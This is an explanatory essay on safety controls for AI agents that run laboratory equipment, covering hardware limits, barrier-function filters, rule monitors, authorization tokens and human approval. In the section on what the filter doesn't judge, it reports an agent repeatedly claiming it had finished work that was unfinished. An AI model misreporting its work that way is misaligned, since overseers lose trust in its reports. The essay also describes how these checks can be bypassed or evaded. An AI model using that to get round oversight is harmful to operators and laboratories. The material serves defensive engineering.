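The Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, already uses AI agents on its instruments. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend enforcing physical limits in the device's built-in software or in the library that sends it commands, rather than relying on the agent to respect them. If neither enforces the limits, the tools that the agent calls must do so. They also recommend a cap on the rate of commands and an override that lets an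 operator take over immediately.

One approach is to give the agent a few broad tools instead of many narrow ones. An agent that needs a picture would have one tool that takes a location and returns an image, instead of separate controls for the motors, shutter and detector. This removes many possible mistakes, but a permitted tool can still cause harm. For example, a tool that moves liquid between containers can combine two liquids that react violently.

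Caps are easy to set but easy to get wrong. A cap of ten deletions a minute would have limited the coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds to about 17. A cap on the size of each action also needs a cap on the total. At Texas Tech, a dispenser limited to 100 milligrams at a time could still have put 10 grams in a vessel over 100 doses. A spending cap keeps an agent from emptying an account, but it won't reliably stop the agent from buying very dangerous materials, because some of them are cheap.

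An isolated computing environment is often a *container*, in which a program can use only the files and network connections that an administrator provides. A laboratory agent can't be completely isolated, since it has to send commands to instruments. Du, Yin and colleagues recommend running it on a computer that can reach the instruments directly, usually on a private network. The private network keeps outsiders away, but the agent still has direct access to the equipment. They also warn that add-ons for Pi, an open-source program for running agents, have all the permissions of the user who starts them, so someone has to review the code first.

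An *interlock* is a device that makes a dangerous condition impossible, such as a switch that cuts a laser's power when somebody opens the door. Some protective devices need no power or software. *Safe-SDL* gives relief valves and rupture disks as examples, which release gas when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Automatic protection is essential for processes such as flash Joule heating, which can heat a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, before a person could react. However, engineers size a relief valve for the reactions they expect, and an open-ended agent may propose a reaction that produces gas much faster.

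A restriction does little if the agent can lift it. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes an agent system in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. The system has a read-only mode for analysis, and its policy requires human approval for operations that write to the control system. Operators can change the approval settings with a short typed command while the system is running, which is convenient during a fault but safe only if the agent can't send that command itself.

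### Limits on an X-ray microscope

*EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how several of these restrictions work together. EAA (Experiment Automation Agents) lets an AI model operate an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source. In one trial, the agent focused the microscope by moving an optical part to eight positions and comparing the sharpness of the images.

Each tool that moves equipment first checks that the requested values, such as motor positions, are within a reasonable range. If they aren't, the tool returns an error and the agent has to revise its request. Users can also require human approval for any tool. The tools that run Python or Bash code require it by default, because such code can do almost anything on the computer. Users can confine these tools to a container and restrict their network access.

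The rule about the order of steps is less strict. The agent is supposed to scan a line, adjust the optics and then take an image, but if it departs from this order, it only gets a warning, which it may ignore. During the focusing trial, it ignored the warning and repeated a line scan because the first had shown no clear peak. This was sensible, and a mistake would only have wasted a scan, but a warning would be a poor way to stop a motor from hitting a detector.

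Because the range checks are inside the tools, a Python program that sent commands straight to the motors might bypass them. This is a good reason to put the most important limits in the device itself. Du, Luo and colleagues report how well the agent focused the microscope and found features, but they don't measure how many harmful commands the checks would stop.

### The operational design domain

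An *operational design domain* describes all the conditions in which a system may work, whereas a range check usually tests one number. The term comes from vehicle automation. *Safe-SDL* applies it to laboratories by defining the set of permitted states $\mathcal{C}$ as the states $x$ for which every limit function $c_i(x)$ is at or below zero.

Besides numerical limits, such as a maximum of 120°C for a reactor, the set can include yes-or-no rules. If acid and bleach must never share a container, the limit function is 1 when any container holds both, and 0 otherwise. The same method can express areas a robot arm must avoid, the order of certain steps, or the amount of solvent a fire code allows in the building.

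*Safe-SDL* divides responsibility for these limits. Scientists are responsible for the aims of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers define the limits, and equipment suppliers make sure the hardware stays within them. A scientist who wants a hotter reaction therefore can't raise the maximum temperature on their own.

A state can be within every limit and still be dangerous. A reactor at 90°C is well below a limit of 120°C, but if it contains a fast reaction and the cooling is weak, it may be impossible to keep it below that limit. *Safe-SDL* therefore also defines a *safety envelope*, the set of states from which the system can be kept within its limits. It describes this set with a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside.

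### Slowing down before the limit

A *control barrier function* is such a function $h$ with the further property that, wherever the system is inside the envelope, some available control setting keeps $h$ from falling too fast. A program called a safety filter can use this property to correct the agent's commands.

Take the simplest case, with $h = 120 - T$, and assume for now that the temperature changes only as the heater and cooler direct. The filter requires $h$ to shrink no faster than a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of its present value per minute, which means

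$$\frac{dT}{dt}\le\gamma(120-T).$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ per minute and a present temperature of 110°C, the permitted rise is $0.1\times(120-110)=1$ degree per minute. If the agent requests 5 degrees per minute, the filter reduces it to 1. At 119°C, the filter would allow only 0.1. The temperature can approach 120°C but never exceed it.

If the agent starts at 20°C and always asks for 5 degrees per minute, the filter allows that rate until the reactor reaches 70°C. Reaching 119°C then takes another 39 minutes, so the whole climb takes 49 minutes, compared with about 20 without the filter. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.5 delays the first correction until 110°C and shortens the climb to about 23 minutes. But the heater then has to slow down much more sharply near the limit, so the choice of $\gamma$ depends on how fast the equipment can respond.

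For a system with many temperatures, pressures and positions, engineers write the change in its state as $\dot{x}=f(x)+g(x)u$. Here $u$ is the control setting, such as heater power, $g(x)$ is the effect of that setting, and $f(x)$ is everything that would happen anyway, such as heat from a reaction. If the agent wants the setting $u_{\text{AI}}$, the filter chooses

$$u^*=\arg\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{AI}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\gamma h(x).$$

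The filter picks the permitted setting closest to the agent's choice, and changes nothing if that choice is permitted. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard result that if $h$ is a control barrier function and the system starts in the safe region, this filter keeps it there for all later time.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

That result assumes that $f(x)$ is right. Suppose the model omits a reaction that adds 2 degrees per minute. At 110°C, the filter permits 1 degree per minute from the heater, but the temperature rises by 3. At 120°C, the filter stops the heating, but the temperature still rises by 2. Above 120°C, the filter requires cooling at $\gamma(T-120)$ degrees per minute, which balances the reaction only at 140°C.

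In general, unmodelled heating of $q$ degrees per minute moves the final temperature to $120+q/\gamma$. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system with disturbances stays inside a "relaxation" of the original safe region. Here the relaxed limit is 140°C, which helps only if the reactor can survive that temperature.

Real reactions are worse, because they speed up as they get warmer. If the unmodelled heating doubles with every 10 degrees and is more than about 0.53 degrees per minute at 120°C, this filter's cooling won't catch up with it at any temperature. A stronger cooler wouldn't help, because the filter sets the amount of cooling without counting the unmodelled heating. Engineers could correct for this by feeding the measured rate of warming back into the filter.

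Even with a perfect model, the filter can fail if the cooling is too weak. Suppose the model correctly predicts that the reaction adds 4 degrees per minute, but the cooler can remove only 2. The temperature will then rise by at least 2 degrees per minute. At 110°C the rule permits a rise of only 1, so no setting satisfies it. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts between safety limits and equipment limits, and derives ways to check for them in advance in linear systems.

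In this example, $120-T$ was never a valid barrier function. The laboratory has to limit the ingredients as well as the temperature. Using half as much of the main reagent in the same volume of solvent might roughly halve the heating to 2 degrees per minute, a rate the cooler could just match. The laboratory has to set this limit before the reaction starts, when the thermometer still shows a safe temperature.

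A third problem arises when the control acts too indirectly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that a filter can't enforce the barrier condition where the control has no immediate effect on the rate at which $h$ changes. For example, if a heater warms a liquid through a metal jacket, the liquid keeps getting hotter for a while after the heater is off. More elaborate barrier functions can handle some of these delays by also limiting the jacket's temperature. But once a robot has mixed two incompatible liquids, there may be no control left to adjust.

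Barrier functions therefore suit robot arms and well-understood heating better than new chemistry. The more novel an agent's reaction is, the less reason there is to trust the model that predicts its behavior. *Safe-SDL* presents the method as a framework and leaves deployment results to later versions, so it doesn't show how often such filters would prevent accidents in a working laboratory.

### Turning written rules into checks

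Most laboratory limits exist as sentences in manuals, and someone has to turn them into something a controller can check. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, automate this step. For example, one rule about hydrochloric acid forbids mixing it with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. A language model converts the rule into six fields:

- the type of rule, here chemical incompatibility
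- the substances
- the actions it applies to: pouring, transferring and mixing
- the condition to check, which is that the destination doesn't already contain an incompatible substance
- the severity
- the response, which is to block the action

A program then turns the fields into a *monitor*. Whenever the robot is about to pour something, the monitor checks the action against a record of what each container holds, then allows, changes or blocks it. The language model runs beforehand and has no part in these decisions, so an agent can't use persuasion to get an exception.

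To train and test the translation, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts. Rewording these rules produced 812 examples, which five people with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed. On rules from kinds of sources it hadn't seen in training, the model was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule covers, but it reproduced the exact condition only 23 percent of the time.

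The most informative test replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe:

| Version | Unsafe scenarios caught, out of 70 | False alarms, out of 30 safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 7 | 1 |
| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard | 41 | 7 |
| Perfect translation of the rules | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard missed 29 unsafe scenarios. Perfect translation would have caught 13 of them. Every version missed the other 16 because the library had no monitor for them. The missing monitors included one that tracks heat-releasing reactions, so LabGuard would not protect a reactor from the hazard that the temperature filter above failed to stop.

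Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5 percent with monitors built with the untrained language model to 23.8 percent with monitors built with the final version. Because both figures come from setups with a guard, the replay is better evidence that the guard itself helps.

They also connected the monitors to a robot controller in a simulated laboratory. The guard intervened in at most 0.5 percent of the robot's steps, and success at heating a liquid rose from 33 to 47 percent, with large variation between runs. In a pouring task designed to go wrong, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. Part of the guard resembles a barrier function and keeps the robot's joints away from their limits, but Yang and colleagues don't claim that it provides a barrier function's mathematical guarantee.

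These tests took place in simulation, where the record of each container's contents is presumably accurate. In a real laboratory, a wrong label could make a dangerous mixture look safe. LabGuard is useful as an extra check, particularly for known incompatibilities, but it missed 29 of 70 staged hazards, so it can't be the only safeguard against fire.

### What restrictions cost a search

Restrictions can also prevent good discoveries. If a catalyst works only at 150°C, an agent that can't exceed 120°C will never discover that it works. The share of possible experiments ruled out can grow quickly with the number of limits. If an experiment has ten adjustable quantities and the agent may use only the lower half of each range, it can reach 1 in 1,024 of the possible combinations. With nine-tenths of each range, it can reach about 35 percent. Good results aren't spread evenly across the combinations,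 so the share of them lost could be much smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term selective discovery for the problem of how efficiently a search can avoid catastrophes. Besides the robot that must never hit a wall, they proposed a harder test. A search program stores the best example of each kind of product in its own place on a map. It gets one list of kinds to develop and another to avoid. It must choose which examples to build on so that it produces excellent results for the first list without ever finding a good result for the second. They suggest that relationships between the kinds might help, since the program could stay away from anything closely related to the forbidden ones.

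This would be a useful test, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the program knows from the start what to avoid. It would also be difficult when good and bad results are similar. A better insecticide, for instance, may be chemically close to something that poisons people.

Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reliably steer an open-ended process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can. But when Australia released cane toads to control a pest, the toads damaged the local ecology and did not solve the pest problem.

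Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe, or giving it a "novelty budget" that limits how much each product may differ from the last. Unlike the first proposal, a novelty budget does not limit how far the search can eventually go. An agent allowed to raise the temperature by 10 degrees per experiment can still go from 20 to 220°C in 20 experiments, so the laboratory also needs to set a fixed maximum or decide again, after a certain number of steps, whether the agent may continue.

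### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that open-ended AI faces a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third". They call the trade-off structural and illustrate it with a triangle, but they don't prove it.

OpenClaw, for example, reportedly had more than 300,000 users and more than 5,400 add-on skills in its registry within 60 days of its launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This is consistent with a trade-off between rapid growth and security, but there is no slower-growing system to compare it with. The vulnerabilities might also have come from careless programming that would have been easy to avoid.

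Taken literally, the claim is false. A reaction in a tiny droplet can be faster, cheaper and safer than the same reaction in a litre flask, and the savings can pay for more unusual experiments. A relief valve makes a reactor safer without slowing it down or making its reactions less original. A laboratory that hasn't yet taken such steps can improve safety, speed and originality at once.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible: once a laboratory has made all the easy improvements, it faces a trade-off. Suppose its one reviewer works eight hours a day and needs two hours to examine a new kind of reaction properly. The laboratory can run four a day. To run eight, it has to halve the time spent on each review or choose more familiar reactions that take an hour to review. A second reviewer would remove the conflict, so the trade-off here comes from a shortage of reviewers, not from open-endedness.

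Open-endedness could still make the shortage permanent. If each year's proposals are further from what reviewers know, each may take longer to examine, and eventually no budget will be large enough. But the definition of novelty measures only surprise, so it doesn't imply that reviews will take longer. To prove the trade-off, Sheth and colleagues would need a further assumption linking surprise to review time or the chance of harm.

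### Do limits defeat the purpose?

Sheth and colleagues don't want to restrict open-ended AI across the board, and they argue that the right balance between caution and exploration depends on the setting. Drug discovery, for instance, may need slower and more conservative exploration, while a self-driving car needs quick, predictable responses and therefore less novelty. This is their reply to the objections that limits may be either ineffective or so restrictive that they destroy the main benefits of open-ended search, and that caution will delay valuable discoveries.

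This reply addresses the worry about art and games better than the worry about science. Scientific discovery is one of the main reasons for building open-ended AI, and also where Sheth and colleagues want tighter limits. *Safe-SDL* admits that fixed limits confine a laboratory to conditions already studied, and it proposes research on limits that widen as evidence accumulates.

A better approach is for the laboratory to limit the agent's physical experiments more tightly than its simulations. The agent can propose and simulate reactions at 150°C while its furnace is limited to 120°C. If one of these reactions looks promising, a safety engineer can check that the cooling is strong enough and then raise the furnace's limit for a single small batch. The laboratory still finds the catalyst, but a few days later than it would have without the limit.

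The claim that limits are ineffective is partly right for rules that software has to interpret, as LabGuard's misses show. It is much less convincing when equipment such as a furnace has no connection to the agent.

If even the first trial could start a pandemic, widening a limit for one small batch is too dangerous. Some discoveries may then have to wait until there is a safer method, and a few may never be made.

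## Checking each action before it runs

An agent that can use a laser can usually also misuse it, so the laboratory has to check commands as well as restrict access to equipment. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that checks commands in trapped-ion experiments, where electric fields hold charged atoms in a vacuum. They used it at Duke University and attacked it on a second system at the University of Maryland.

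The agent, a Claude model from Anthropic, writes its own programs, or "scripts", to control the lasers, voltages and radio signals. It is meant to reach the equipment only through the safety filter, a program that forwards only commands with an *authorization token*, a digital permit tied to the command's exact contents. The main danger is damage to expensive apparatus, so the system has not had to prevent a fatal fire or the escape of a pathogen.

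### One command from proposal to log

Suppose the agent wants to find the frequency at which a calcium ion absorbs red laser light. It writes a script that fires the laser at a series of frequencies and measures the ion's response. The script then goes through seven steps:

1. *Proposal.* The agent submits the script to the filter. If the filter can't process it, there is no token and nothing runs.
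2. *Fixing the final form.* The filter has to judge exactly what will run, so changing one digit afterwards makes the token useless. If a value is still open, such as "the next free sample", there is nothing definite to approve. The scheme that Wu and colleagues propose for high-risk AI actions refuses such a request and treats the completed version as a new one.
3. *Simulation.* A program screens the text for forbidden commands. The filter then runs the script on a separate computer, with software models in place of the devices, and lists every operation the script would perform. If that computer doesn't respond, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person.
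4. *Comparison with limits.* The filter compares every frequency, voltage and pulse with the limits that the operator has set for that device. A single value over its limit blocks the script. If the operator has set no limits for a device, the filter is supposed to block the script and ask a person, who can add limits or approve that one call.
5. *Token.* If every value is within its limits, the filter issues a token for a single use. An unclear result earns no token.
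6. *Execution.* The control software runs the script, which uses up the token. If two requests try to use the same token at once, at most one can succeed.
7. *Log.* The filter adds the call and its decision to a permanent log. The agent reads the results, and if it revises the script, the new version starts again at step 1. If nobody can tell whether a run finished, the operator should hold further commands to that equipment until someone has checked it.

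A check may not settle whether an action can run, either because information is missing or because the decision needs more authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "hold" for an action that is waiting for a required condition and "escalate" for one that needs a further decision, such as a person's approval. If a thermometer is offline for a minute, a hold is enough. An action involving an unfamiliar device needs escalation because someone still has to set a limit for that device.

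### The automatic and human routes

Most scripts get their tokens automatically, without human review. An operator has to issue the token for sensitive actions, mainly those that could damage hardware irreversibly. Wang and colleagues also want a person to approve switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, because without it all the ions are lost and someone has to reload the trap.

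Instruments that the simulator doesn't cover also need tokens issued by a person. In one experiment, this human control allowed the agent to use a separate waveform generator to cancel magnetic noise from the power line. Before the correction, the signal from the ion's quantum state first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds. Afterwards it lasted about 1.5 milliseconds.

A human token can cover several uses and stays valid across sessions until someone revokes it. This saves work, as approving a whole campaign does in the Toronto laboratory, but some of the riskiest calls can then have the longest-lasting permits. An operator who approves ten uses on Monday may not look again before the tenth use on Friday.

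Two devices are off limits to the agent. One lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the filter rejects any script that operates its valve or high-voltage line. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap, which has its own power supply and no interface to the agent. The oven is better protected, because the agent couldn't switch it on even if the filter's settings were wrong.

### Testing the filter

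Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't mean to cause harm. To find where the filter's protection ends, they ran 1,932 test scripts written by a language model or a person and compared the filter's response to each with a prediction. The filter rejected every intended action that went over a declared limit, even when the excess built up over many repetitions.

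About 250 further tests examined the filter's internal workings. The testers couldn't use a token twice or for a different tool, and they couldn't forge or erase the log. Modifying an approved script cancelled its approval. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, the Maryland laboratory QLab's own account, reports that the filter blocked every unsafe or disallowed request, but the campaign also found that the filter still had gaps in its protection against deliberate evasion.

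False rejections matter too, since people may be tempted to bypass a gate that keeps stopping harmless work. The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in the test. By the $3/n$ rule, the false rejection rate for similar scripts is probably below 0.5 percent, or fewer than two a day in a laboratory that runs 400 commands a day.

Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the filter's fixed rules, which leave no decision to a language model. Fixed rules make the filter consistent, but if a limit is too strict, the filter will reject the same harmless script every time. The calibration scripts were also relatively easy to judge, because none of their steps depended on a measurement made during the run.

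The campaign can't show how often an agent would cause trouble in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues plan a long unattended run to measure that.

### What the filter doesn't judge

The filter checks whether a script stays within hardware limits, not whether the experiment makes sense. During the work on magnetic noise, the agent made mistakes that didn't break any hardware limit. It repeatedly reported that it had finished when it hadn't, and the researchers had to point out errors in its curve fitting that would have exaggerated the improvement.

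A meaningless experiment mostly wastes time in a physics laboratory but could be dangerous in a chemistry laboratory, so a filter there would also need rules about substances, like those in LabGuard.

The operator is responsible for setting the right limits. Suppose two lasers shine on the same component, and each is allowed up to 60 percent of the power the component can withstand. Both can pass their individual checks and together deliver 120 percent. The filter can prevent this only if the operator has also set a limit on their combined power.

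Wang and colleagues are less clear about devices that the operator forgot to declare. In describing the design, they write that the filter blocks such devices and asks a person, but in summarizing the tests, they write that undeclared channels are outside the filter's scope and pass through. An operator should therefore check the list of declared devices against the actual wiring rather than rely on the filter to detect omissions.

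### When the next step depends on a measurement

Simulation is much harder when a script chooses its next step based on a measurement. Suppose a script counts photons and uses the count to pick one of two laser settings. The simulated photon counter always returns zero, so the simulation follows only the branch for a count of zero. Twenty such choices in a row give $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible paths. A loop that repeats until a measurement gives the desired result may have no fixed number of paths.

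Wang and colleagues therefore vouch only for scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements, and the filter rejects scripts it detects as adaptive. The agent can still adapt between scripts by reading one result, writing the next script and submitting it for a new check.

This rule would be awkward in chemistry, where turning off the heater when a reaction gets too hot is a safety measure. Building that response into the heater's controller, where engineers can test it thoroughly, would be better than letting the agent write it again for each experiment. A maximum temperature set in the controller also applies whichever branch a script takes.

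### Simulating a liquid-handling robot

For a robot that moves liquids, the simulation has to start from the current contents of the wells and the positions of the plates. Delley and colleagues' software keeps a digital record of every plate, well and pipette tip. Before the robot runs a block of commands, the software copies this record and tries the commands on the copy. It can skip waiting times, so an agent can test a long procedure quickly without using any materials.

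In one trial, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent then mixed the liquid with seven tips instead.

The new plan avoided the collision but distorted the measurements. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, which added about 41 percent to the intended dose when the robot next used them. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so it appeared to deliver too little. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with a different tip left dry.

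The simulation had tracked volumes and positions but not the film. With food dye, this omission wasted only some time and material. With a reactive chemical, an extra 41 percent could be dangerous even though the simulation had shown no problem.

### Safe-SDL's transaction

*Safe-SDL* organises its checks as a *transaction*, a term from databases for a set of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Its protocol has six phases:

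| Phase | *Safe-SDL* | Closest step at Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Create | the agent requests a change and gives its reasons | the agent submits a script |
| Read | software reserves the equipment and records the sensor readings | not part of the filter's check |
| Undergo simulation | a model predicts the whole course of the experiment | a simulator lists the device operations |
| Test | software compares the prediction with the permitted states | the filter compares each operation with its limits |
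| Do | the equipment runs, and stops if it departs too far from the prediction | the equipment runs a script that has a token |
| Confirm | sensors check the result, and software releases the equipment | the agent reads the results |

The main difference is that the Duke filter simulates only what the devices will do, while *Safe-SDL* proposes also simulating what the materials will do. In its example, an agent plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature will jump to 300°C, more than the reactor can handle, so the software rejects the plan. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. A filter that checked only the pump's limits might have allowed the first plan.

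This protection requires a good model of the reaction. *Safe-SDL* notes that a new reaction may need cautious assumptions about heat until someone has measured it. It recommends quick, simple models for routine operations and detailed ones for dangerous or unfamiliar ones. For open-ended AI, the slow and uncertain simulations will therefore often matter most.

The confirmation phase can fail too. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made the intended product along with an unwanted one of the same mass. The instrument identified substances by mass and at first couldn't distinguish the two products, so the system went on to the next reactions and produced a complicated mixture. The remedy was a second kind of measurement. A laboratory should add one wherever mistaking one substance for another would make the next step dangerous.

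### What rollback can mean

If a phase fails, *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback", although software can't reverse a physical step such as mixing two liquids. *UniLabOS* (2025), which describes one of the systems that *Safe-SDL* draws on, applies rollback to the digital record. When a robot moves a liquid, the software updates the record only after the devices report success and, where possible, a sensor confirms it. Otherwise, the software rolls the record back and reports an error.

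Restoring the old record after an action fails partway can leave the record wrong. Suppose a pump is set to add 10 millilitres of acid to an empty flask but stalls after 6. If the software restores the old record, the flask will appear to be empty, and a program that then repeats the command will bring the total to 16 millilitres.

It would be safer to record that the flask contains between 0 and 10 millilitres, and to delay further additions until someone weighs it. Adding the missing 4 millilitres is then a new action that needs its own check.

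For a physical step, rollback has to mean getting from a half-finished state to a safe one. Depending on the chemistry, this might involve cooling the flask, diluting its contents or even adding the rest of the reagent. Someone has to work out the right response before the run, because stopping halfway can be more dangerous than continuing.

An interrupted experiment can sometimes resume where it stopped. In Delley and colleagues' trial with the narrow trough, a communication failure interrupted the robot while it was working on the last of four dyes. The digital record still showed which steps were complete, so the agent continued from there without repeating the first three dyes.

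### How an approval goes stale

An action can also become unsafe after someone has correctly approved it. Wu and colleagues note that evidence may expire, the equipment or the rules may change, or the agent may alter the action. A token tied to the exact contents of a command protects only against the last of these.

Suppose a pump adds a reagent to a litre of liquid over 30 minutes, and the reaction gives off 300 watts of heat. A cooling jacket removes 10 watts for each degree the liquid is warmer than the coolant, so the liquid settles 30 degrees above the coolant. With coolant at 10°C, that is 40°C, well below the 50°C limit. A chemist approves the run at four o'clock, but the reactor is busy until six.

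Meanwhile, another experiment starts using the same chiller, and the coolant warms to 25°C. The liquid would now settle at 55°C. The command hasn't changed, so the token still matches it.

*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that if a system first decides and then acts, and something beyond its control can make the action impermissible in between, no rule by itself can guarantee that the action is still permissible when it runs. The proof constructs a sequence in which the system approves an action, conditions change so that the action is no longer permissible, and the action still runs.

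A second check just before the action still leaves a gap, because conditions may change after it. Asking a person only moves the gap to the time between their approval and the action. The gap doesn't matter if nothing relevant can change during it, for instance because the system has locked everything the decision depends on. Reserving the chiller, as in *Safe-SDL*'s read phase, would keep other experiments from using it but wouldn't stop it from breaking down.

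Even so, a shorter gap is much safer. Suppose relevant changes happen at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one during a two-hour wait is $1-e^{-0.2}$, or about 18 percent. During a one-second wait, it is about 1 in 36,000.

### Execution grants

Wu and colleagues propose an *execution grant*, a permit for one exact action that the system checks again when it is used. The action, the evidence and the version of the rules must all match those in the original decision, and the evidence must still be valid. If anything is unresolved, the system refuses the action. A grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", after which it cannot be used again.

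For the reactor, the grant might require coolant at 15°C or below and expire at half past six. At six o'clock, the controller reads 25°C and does not start the pump. It would also keep the pump off if the sensor didn't respond. The chemist can wait for the coolant to cool, or the agent can propose running the pump at half speed. This would halve the heat and keep the liquid at 40°C, but it would be a new action and need a new approval.

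Wu and colleagues tested a small version of the scheme on simulated money transfers. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they sent a request to use a grant at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no transfer went through after a revocation. They leave physical equipment to future work.

The scheme will need some changes for a laboratory. The basic version requires the recorded circumstances to be identical at approval and at use. If the record contained the exact coolant temperature, a change from 10.0 to 10.1°C would invalidate the grant. The laboratory should therefore record a permitted range instead.

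A more serious difficulty is that conditions can change while an action is running. A computer can check and complete a money transfer in one indivisible step, but the reagent takes half an hour to add, and the chiller might fail ten minutes after the pump starts. One answer is to divide the addition into 30 one-minute portions and check the temperature before each.

The full dose releases 540 kilojoules, enough to bring a litre of water from 15°C to the boil without cooling. A single portion would warm it by only about 4.3 degrees. With coolant at 15°C, the liquid settles at 45°C. If the cooling failed completely just after a check, the next portion would bring the liquid to about 49°C, still below the limit, and the following check would stop the pump.

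This works only if each portion reacts before the next one arrives. If unreacted reagent builds up in the vessel, it will keep producing heat after the pump stops.

### Old approvals in working systems

In Delley and colleagues' system, the agent can test a script in advance, and the software checks it again against the current record just before the robot starts. In supervised runs, the operator's approval applies only to the script that passed the check. If another run has emptied a well since the first check, the second can catch this, provided the record is correct. It would miss a leak that no sensor had detected.

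The Duke filter is less strict. It stores each script that passes and approves identical copies without another simulation. These approvals don't expire, so an operator who tightens a limit also has to cancel the old approvals by hand. Otherwise, a script that the new limit forbids may still run.

Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement because re-simulating every stored script after each change would take too long during routine tuning. They could instead store the version number of the limits with each approval and repeat the simulation only when the agent next submits that script. This would fit Wu and colleagues' rule that a change of policy invalidates earlier decisions, and the operator would no longer have to remember to cancel anything.

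Cancelling an approval also requires a working connection. In UniLabOS, the laboratory's local computers continue with queued tasks when they lose contact with the outside network. This keeps a network fault from ruining an experiment, but a chemist at home couldn't withdraw an approval during the outage. The local controller could still enforce an expiry time, so approvals for dangerous steps should expire soon after the planned start.

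## Human approval before execution

An approval is worthless if the person who gave it didn't understand the request, even if it matches the command exactly and expires on time. People are slow, get tired, and tend to trust a machine that has usually been right. A laboratory therefore has to decide how often to ask for approval and what to show the people who give it.

### Every action, selected actions or a whole campaign

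Suppose that reviewing one action takes five minutes. Reviewing all 400 actions that the imaginary laboratory runs in a day would take about 33 hours, which is most of the working day for five people. If people review only the 40 actions that aren't routine, one person can do it in 3.3 hours.

A reviewer may need only five minutes to check a familiar reaction at an untried temperature, but could need two hours for a new kind of reaction. The four new reactions would then fill the reviewer's whole day, and the other 36 procedures would take another three hours. *Campaign approval*, in which one approval covers a series of actions within stated limits, can save most of those three hours. If the 36 daily procedures belong to a six-day series, a chemist can spend one hour on the limits for all 216 instead of 18 hours reviewing them separately.

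| Form of approval | Reviewer's time | What the reviewer judges | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 33 hours a day | each command | the reviewer stops reading |
| Selected actions | 3.3 hours a day | the commands that the sorting picks out | the sorting treats a harmful action as routine |
| Whole campaign | 1 hour per 216 procedures | the limits | a bad limit applies to every procedure |

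A chemist who approves a bad limit may let the same mistake happen 216 times, whereas a single bad command that a reviewer overlooks runs only once. Campaign approval therefore works best where a single mistake does little harm and the limits are easy to state.

### A campaign in Toronto

The Toronto trial used campaign approval on a real instrument, with an agent measuring 28 small wells to compare oxidants. The researcher gave the agent the requirements, and the agent drafted limits covering the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the wells it could use, and the volume and number of injections (an injection is one measurement of one sample). The researcher approved these limits once and enabled execution in a separate step. The agent could then choose and submit measurements without asking again, while software checked each request.

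Liu and colleagues counted 465 tool calls by the agent in the main project room. The software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on execution | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

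Each refusal came with a reason, and the agent changed its approach. For instance, when it tried to inject a sample before it had permission, it received an error and posted a request for the researcher instead.

None of the 12 refused requests was dangerous. The checks decide which requests reach the instrument, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The agent's longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, and the checks stopped nothing during nearly all of it. This is good evidence that the agent could do useful work within narrow limits, but it shows little about how the checks would handle an agent that tried to get past them.

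The approval procedure also had a gap. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for a measurement of every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record without going through the approval step. The researcher was entitled to make this change, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But the same route might have accepted a mistyped limit of 300. A change to the limits should require a new approval that shows the old and new values side by side.

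The limit didn't cover every injection, either. It left out one blank sample and the 11 single injections the agent had made before the researcher approved the campaign, which brought the total to 32. The uncounted injections hardly matter when each one normally uses 0.2 microlitres, but a cap on a dangerous reagent should count every use, whichever campaign it belongs to.

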